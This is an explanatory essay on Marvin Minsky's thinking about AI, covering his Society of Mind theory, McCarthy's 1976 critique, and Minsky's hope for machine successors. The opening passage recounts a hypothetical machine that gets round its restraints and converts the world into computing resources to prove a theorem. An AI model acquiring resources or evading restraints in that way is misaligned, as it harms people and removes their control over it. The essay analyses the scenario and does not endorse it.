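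The machine in this story has interpreted its instructions correctly. Its only goal is to find a proof, and more computing power makes a proof more likely. Its goal gives no value to farms, cities or people, so it has no reason to leave them alone. A machine built to make as many paper clips as possible would take the same resources. "Instrumental convergence" means that very different final goals can lead to the same intermediate goal in this way. The story also gives a reason why a machine with no malice would get round its restraints, which the control argument in Life mostly lacked.

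A machine can understand what people want without having that as its goal, if it was never built to care. The story therefore survives the common objection that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely realise that nobody wanted this. It probably would realise it. Minsky blamed the stupidly literal behaviour of computers on their lack of common sense, so he might have expected a smarter machine to understand the request better.

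The attribution leads back to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Its 2003 edition says that Minsky "once suggested" the scenario, but gives no date or place. The story was in circulation by 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, discussed it in *Creating Friendly AI*. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts a larger version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2014, in which the machine converts the whole solar system into computing material.

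Minsky probably told the story in a talk or a conversation. The attribution is more trustworthy than the Life forecast because it comes from two specialists and fits what he wrote elsewhere, and he apparently did not deny it in the thirteen years between that edition and his death. But it records only the idea, without his wording, so nobody can tell how seriously he meant it.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes months of expert-guided work, so the proof did not require a planet full of supercomputers. But it hardly tests Minsky's reasoning, which concerns a machine that pursues the goal on its own and is free to gather resources. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann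 Hypothesis*, sees the result as a warning sign because the same methods might make AI better at building AI. That worry is about machines' abilities rather than their goals, which were the subject of Minsky's story.

### McCarthy's reply

In September 1976, John McCarthy commented on a draft paper in which Minsky discussed science fiction about AI. McCarthy told him that recounting science fiction writers' opinions was "inadequate" for a paper billed as a discussion of the problems of AI.

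Minsky mainly complained that stories distort the risks. A writer needs a conflict between roughly equal opponents, in which one person's effort makes the difference. The writer also has to keep the characters from thinking of some idea until the climax, although in real life most people would think of it years earlier. If so, people would have taken many of the obvious precautions long before a real HAL existed.

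McCarthy then distinguished programs that give advice from programs with "operational powers". He argued that nobody should give a program they do not understand well the power to act where it could cause a disaster. Even for advice, he distinguished using a program to get ideas from trusting whatever it recommends.

McCarthy also thought it would be difficult and inappropriate to give machines motives like those of people. Human goals can outlive the needs that produced them, they shift when a person is tired, and they evolved for a way of life that has mostly disappeared. He preferred a machine that obeyed its user and fully described the consequences of every action it was considering, and he believed this was attainable. He accepted that there would be dangers, but he didn't think they would be the ones in the stories.

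His criticism of fiction is fair, and Minsky was still relying on the same kind of example eight years later. But the argument in the afterword does not depend on a battle between equals. Delegation can go wrong without one, and the machine in the Riemann story has no opponent.

The rule about operational powers would stop Colossus and HAL, but it would do less to stop the genie, which only has to give advice. Someone who asks a machine what to want and then follows its recommendation has handed over control without connecting the machine to anything. McCarthy's warning against trusting advice covers this case, but Minsky expected people to be too lazy to follow it.

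Disclosure is a good answer to the problem in *The Monkey's Paw*, since the couple would never have made their wish if they had known how the money would come. But disclosure gets harder as plans get more complicated. Nobody could read a complete list of the consequences of running an economy, so the machine would have to pick out the important ones. Choosing well would require knowing what the user cares about, and Minsky doubted that people could tell a machine that.

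Obedience has a similar problem, and McCarthy's description of human motives makes it worse. If people's goals shift when they are tired, a machine has to decide whether to obey the tired person or the rested one. Minsky and McCarthy both believed that human wishes were muddled. McCarthy concluded that engineers should not copy those wishes into machines, and Minsky drew the compatible conclusion that people could not give machines clear orders.

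McCarthy still had the better practical proposal. An obedient machine that explained its plans, even incompletely, would be much safer than one with ambitions of its own. Minsky never showed that an obedient machine was impossible to build, but he gave reasons to expect that people would be tempted to build something else or would stop reading the explanations.

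## How did Minsky think minds work, and why did he welcome machine successors?

Minsky thought people's wishes were muddled because he did not believe that anyone has a single self. In *Smart Machines* (1996), he argued that crediting a decision to an inner self explains nothing about how people make decisions. He suspected that people like the idea for that reason, since it lets them stop wondering why they do what they do. His theory replaces the self with many processes, each too simple to wish for anything.

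### A tower of blocks

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky argues that a theory can explain a mind only by building it out of things that have no thoughts or feelings, since anything that had them would itself need explaining. He calls these things agents. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes an agent as about the size of a subroutine, a small working part of a computer program. Agents that work together on a bigger job form an agency.

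The book's main example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder is in charge, but it only switches on three others. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End decides when the tower is high enough. Add in turn switches on Find, Get and Put, which depend on still simpler agents for seeing, grasping, moving and letting go. The skill comes from the way the agents are connected, because no agent can build a tower by itself. Builder cannot see or hold a block, and the agent for grasping has no information about towers.

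This hierarchy is too simple. If Find looks for any block, it may pick one that is holding up the tower. Find therefore needs some information about what the child is trying to do, which requires extra connections between agents.

In the late 1960s Minsky, Papert and their students built a robot with a camera and a hand that copied structures made of children's blocks. One researcher tried to find each object by its edges, but some edges were hidden or faint, and others were only decoration. Another tried to recognise surfaces by their texture and shading, but this also worked only sometimes. Minsky concluded that no single method would ever be dependable, and that a mind needs many methods and some way to manage them.

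Agents can also conflict. Muco's MIT course slides, *The Society of Mind* (2015), quote Minsky's principle of "noncompromise": the longer an agent's subordinates disagree, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals. If a child cannot decide whether to add a block or knock the tower down, hunger may take over and the child will go and eat. Singh describes a more constructive response to conflict, in which a managing agent brings in a third agent that sees the problem differently.

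That only works if the mind has more than one way of seeing a problem. In this theory, thinking of an apple activates separate agencies for its colour, shape and taste, and others for its price and where to find one. Minsky thought people who understand something in only one way don't really understand it, because they get stuck when that way fails.

Some agents deal only with other agents. Minsky imagined an A-brain connected to the outside world and a B-brain connected to the A-brain. The B-brain can be useful without understanding the problem, since it only has to detect that the A-brain is repeating itself. Other agents, called suppressors, block a bad action, while censors block the thoughts that usually lead to it. Minsky suspected that knowledge of what not to do might make up most of what people know. This knowledge would be hard to notice because it works by preventing thoughts and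 actions.

### Emotions as ways to think

*The Emotion Machine* (2006) applies the theory to feelings. Minsky argued that each emotion is a way of thinking, in which the mind turns some of its resources on and others off. Fear, for example, turns on the resources that help people protect themselves. His view differs from how people often treat emotions, as additions to thought or obstacles to it.

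The book also describes how a mind changes from one way of thinking to another. A "critic" recognises a kind of problem, and a "selector" switches on the resources likely to help with it. Minsky had given Horgan an example of this in 1993. Someone whose television stops working first treats it as a physical problem and checks the settings and the plug. If that fails, it becomes a social problem of finding a quick, cheap repairman. In the later book's terms, a critic has detected that the physical approach is not working, and a selector has switched to the social one.

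Minsky arranged these processes in six layers, from instinctive reactions up to self-conscious emotions, and each layer deals with the one below it. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) uses the six layers in a proposed computer architecture, because the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's list of what a mind must do doesn't include how a mind represents its own thinking.

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman called the book a major achievement but thought it applied the word "emotion" to too many kinds of control. The criticism is fair. Switching resources on and off is a plausible account of what fear does, but many of the other switches Minsky describes, such as changing from a diagram to a sentence, are not emotions in the ordinary sense.

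Minsky told Discover magazine that the book was "a plan for how to build a machine" and that with five good programmers he could probably build it in three to five years. He was describing a program that switches between ways of thinking, not necessarily a human-level machine.

### Can anyone test the theory?

Singh, who worked at MIT and admired the theory, found that few people had tried to build much of it, although the 1986 book was very popular. One reason is that Minsky wrote the book as a series of one-page essays and scattered the mechanisms among them. This makes the theory hard to build and hard to refute. The general claim rules out little, because almost any working mind could be described as many cooperating processes. Richard Restak, a neurologist who reviewed *The Emotion Machine* for The Washington Post, wrote that Minsky was good at breaking mental activities into parts but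 less good at relating them to what happens in the brain.

Minsky was used to such criticism. *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky*, his own list, includes a 26-page response from 1991 to four reviews of *The Society of Mind*. In interviews, he proposed testing theories of mind by simulation. He told Discover that mathematics can predict the results of a very simple theory, but for anything as complicated as a mind, researchers have to build it and watch what it does. He told Horgan that a machine based on the right theory should develop much as a child does, learning from films and from play. He said researchers could also scan every neuron in someone's brain, for a thousand years if necessary, to check whether the theory held.

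A successful simulation would show that a mind can work this way, but not that human minds do. A pocket calculator, for example, adds correctly but not the way a child does. The brain scan would test whether the theory describes people, but nobody can carry it out.

Minsky's best evidence came from brain damage. One injury can take away a person's ability to name animals, and another the ability to make long-range plans, while leaving many other abilities intact. This is good evidence that brains have specialised parts, but it doesn't specifically support the censors, critics and selectors he proposed to explain how those parts work together.

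### One general method

Many researchers now cite *The Society of Mind* when they make language models work together. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) took its name from Minsky's theory. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) describes that paper's framework as a group of specialised agents that communicate in ordinary language. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) proposes a hierarchy of agents for strategic reasoning. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) says language models have revived Minsky's vision because the agents are now "genuine reasoners rather than rule-following automata".

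That is a large change to the theory. Minsky's agents had to be mindless, or they could not explain where intelligence comes from. He and Papert also thought most agents would be too simple to understand one another's languages, whereas these systems depend on agents that can talk to each other. A team of language models is closer to a committee of experts than to the simple agents Minsky used to explain how a child builds a tower. Such teams may solve problems well, but that is not evidence that a single mind works as Minsky thought.

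The success of the individual models is harder to explain with Minsky's theory. In 1991 he rejected the idea that one huge network might learn everything by itself, because evolution had needed a billion years to produce the human brain by that kind of search. He later told Discover that neural networks were making little progress because they were too simple, and that they could not do logical reasoning. Today's language models are neural networks, and developers train them with a few general procedures, mainly predicting text and then rewarding good answers. The same model can hold a conversation, write a program and prove a theorem. Minsky overestimated how much variety engineers would have to design by hand.

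Minsky may still have been right about what a mind contains. Natural selection is also a single general method, and it produced a brain with hundreds of specialised parts. Training could likewise produce many mechanisms inside one network.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The study compared models trained to reason at length with conventional models on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models often produced something like an argument between several people. After adjusting for text length, DeepSeek-R1's output was about 35 percentage points more likely than its conventional counterpart's to include questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to include a change of perspective. On one chemistry problem, its output contained repeated self-corrections, while the conventional model's output contained no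 self-disagreement and gave the wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues then trained small models on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding them only for correct answers and the right format. The models still began to question themselves and change perspective more often. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than those first trained on monologues, particularly early in the puzzle training.

This supports Minsky's view that a mind does better when it can change its approach, but it is weaker support for his claim about diverse machinery. The models had learned from human writing, which is full of arguments, so they may have been reusing a human habit. Also, one network produced all the voices, whereas Minsky thought different agencies needed different internal representations. Closer To Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind* quotes him saying in 2007 that how the brain's parts are insulated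 from each other might matter even more than how they are connected. Researchers could test this on a language model by looking for parts that work largely independently and use different kinds of representation.

### Why a machine could have a mind

Minsky's case for machine minds requires only that a mind be made of mechanisms, however many it needs. In the essay *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, he points out that how an agent changes in response to other agents often matters much more than what it is made of. If so, a machine whose parts affected one another in the right ways would have a mind.

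He compared people who doubted this to people who once thought living things needed a special vital force. After biologists found that hearts are pumps and that cells copy themselves by chemistry, they no longer needed the vital force to explain life. Minsky expected the same to happen to consciousness. He said philosophers who denied that machines could feel were assuming what they set out to prove, that there is "some magical spark that has no detectable properties".

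The comparison with life has a weakness. Growth and reproduction are things that bodies do, so explaining what bodies do was enough to explain them. But many people think that feeling pain is more than behaving as though one were in pain, and an account of mechanisms may not settle whether a machine feels anything. Minsky's answer, which he gave to Horgan, was that consciousness is a "low-grade system for keeping records", and that programs able to retrace their steps are "extremely conscious". But a flight recorder keeps excellent records, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious.

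If the machines that replaced people felt nothing, there might be nobody left to enjoy what they achieved. So Minsky's optimism about machine successors relies on his theory of consciousness, which is one of his least widely accepted beliefs.

### The road to mind-children

*Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), an article for Scientific American, begins with ageing. Average lifespans had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum had stayed near 115. Natural selection does little to keep people alive once they have raised their young. Cells also make random mistakes, and bodies have no master plan to check themselves against. Minsky thought evolution could not produce such a plan, because perfect error correction would stop mutation and leave a species unable to adapt. He concluded that medicine could postpone death but not prevent it.

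Human learning has limits too. Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, had reviewed experiments on how much people remember of texts, pictures and sounds, and found that nobody remembered more than about 2 bits per second for long. At 12 hours a day, that is 86,400 bits a day, about 31.5 million a year, and just over 3 billion in a century, which would fit on a compact disc. Memorising Shakespeare, at 130 million bits, would take four years. Minsky conceded that nobody had good estimates for skills such as painting or skiing, so the total may leave out much of what people learn.

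Minsky's solution was to replace the body and then the brain. Surgeons already replaced some organs. They could not swap one brain for another, because the patient would lose the knowledge and processes that make up a person's identity. But they could replace worn-out parts of the brain, attach new ones through tiny electrodes, and continue until nothing of the original was left.

Minsky argued that engineers could build a substitute for part of a brain without copying every detail, because each part has evolved to tolerate small variations in the parts it depends on. The substitute only has to reproduce the original's important effects on other parts. To show that the job was manageable, he imagined a million machines that each built a thousand components per second. Together they could make a trillion components in about 17 minutes. Elsewhere in the article, he puts the number of synapses,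 the connections between brain cells, at a hundred trillion. Building that many components would take about 28 hours. Finding out which effects are important is harder, and faster manufacturing would not help with it.

Minsky also thought engineers could design minds that ran a million times faster than ours, because events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells. Such a mind would live through a year in roughly half a minute and a human lifetime in about an hour. At a million times Landauer's learning rate, it could take in those 3 billion bits in 26 minutes. But a brain does an enormous number of things at once, so a machine with parts a million times faster would not necessarily think a million times faster. A fast mind would still have to wait for seeds to grow and experiments to finish.

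Minsky said that people who followed this path would be making themselves into machines, so he saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace "us". He preferred the view of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who called future intelligent machines our "mind-children".

Before writing the article, Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences. He was amazed that at least three quarters of the people seemed to think lives were already too long. They asked whether living five hundred years would be boring, and what they would do if they outlived their friends. His scientist friends mostly wanted the extra centuries to solve problems. Minsky suspected that the others secretly felt they did not deserve to live so long, and he worried that people so resigned to death might be dangerous.

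These polls were informal and concerned long life, not machine successors. Still, people who do not want to live five hundred years are unlikely to want a replacement brain, and Minsky explained their answers away instead of considering whether they had a point. He ended the article by answering the question in its title: "Yes, but they will be our children."

### Are they our children?

The article describes people becoming machines by gradually replacing parts of their brains, and engineers building new minds from scratch. Minsky's argument about identity applies only to gradual replacement. If a brain transplant fails because it loses a person's knowledge and mental processes, a machine that never had them cannot be a continuation of that person.

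Even the gradual route has a problem. If engineers can copy a brain, they can leave the original in place. Then there are two people with the same memories, and the original person will still grow old and die.

Minsky would probably reply that we can welcome separately built machines even if they aren't us, since our children aren't us either. Parents can be glad that their children will outlive them and know more than they do. This is a better argument than the one about identity, but it depends on what the machines are like. People welcome children partly because they expect to love them, share a way of life with them, and not be pushed aside by them. A machine would not meet those expectations merely because people had built it.

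When Horgan objected in 1993 that science done by machines would not be human science, Minsky called him "a racist" and described people as "dressed up chimpanzees". The charge of racism makes sense only if the machines would have minds worth valuing as much as ours. If they did, it would be wrong to dismiss their work because of what they were made of. But someone could accept that and still object to machines taking people's place, just as someone can respect foreigners without wanting them to invade.

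Minsky saw that much depended on how people designed their successors. He asked what these mind-children should know, how many there should be, and "who should decide their attributes?" He did not answer these questions, but observed that no popular system of ethics was ready for them. He also warned against creating cultures and other "super-persons" that get locked into forms that cannot grow.

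Minsky thought children learn many of their goals from the people they are attached to. He thought a parent's praise teaches a child what is worth wanting, not how to get it. His theory suggests that machines might learn values in the same way. But if a machine thought a million times faster than a human, a ten-second wait for a parent's reply would seem like nearly four months, and the machine could learn a great deal from other sources in that time.

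Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, have a related worry about today's systems. Developers give AI models values mainly by having people rate the models' answers. They compare this method to a parent correcting a child and argue that it cannot work for billions of agents. They would rely on institutions instead, as human societies rely on courts and markets. Governments would run AI systems with explicit values, such as fairness and due process, to check the systems of companies and other branches of government, and people would keep a role throughout.

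This would spread the decision about values among many people, which is safer than leaving it to whoever builds the fastest machine. It also assumes that people will still be there to take part, and Minsky's own plans were less clear about that. He told Discover that smart robots were needed to do housework and look after the old, but also that people are not the end of evolution. A household robot should take its goals from its owners, but a successor would need goals that still made sense after its owners were gone, and Minsky never explained where those would come from.
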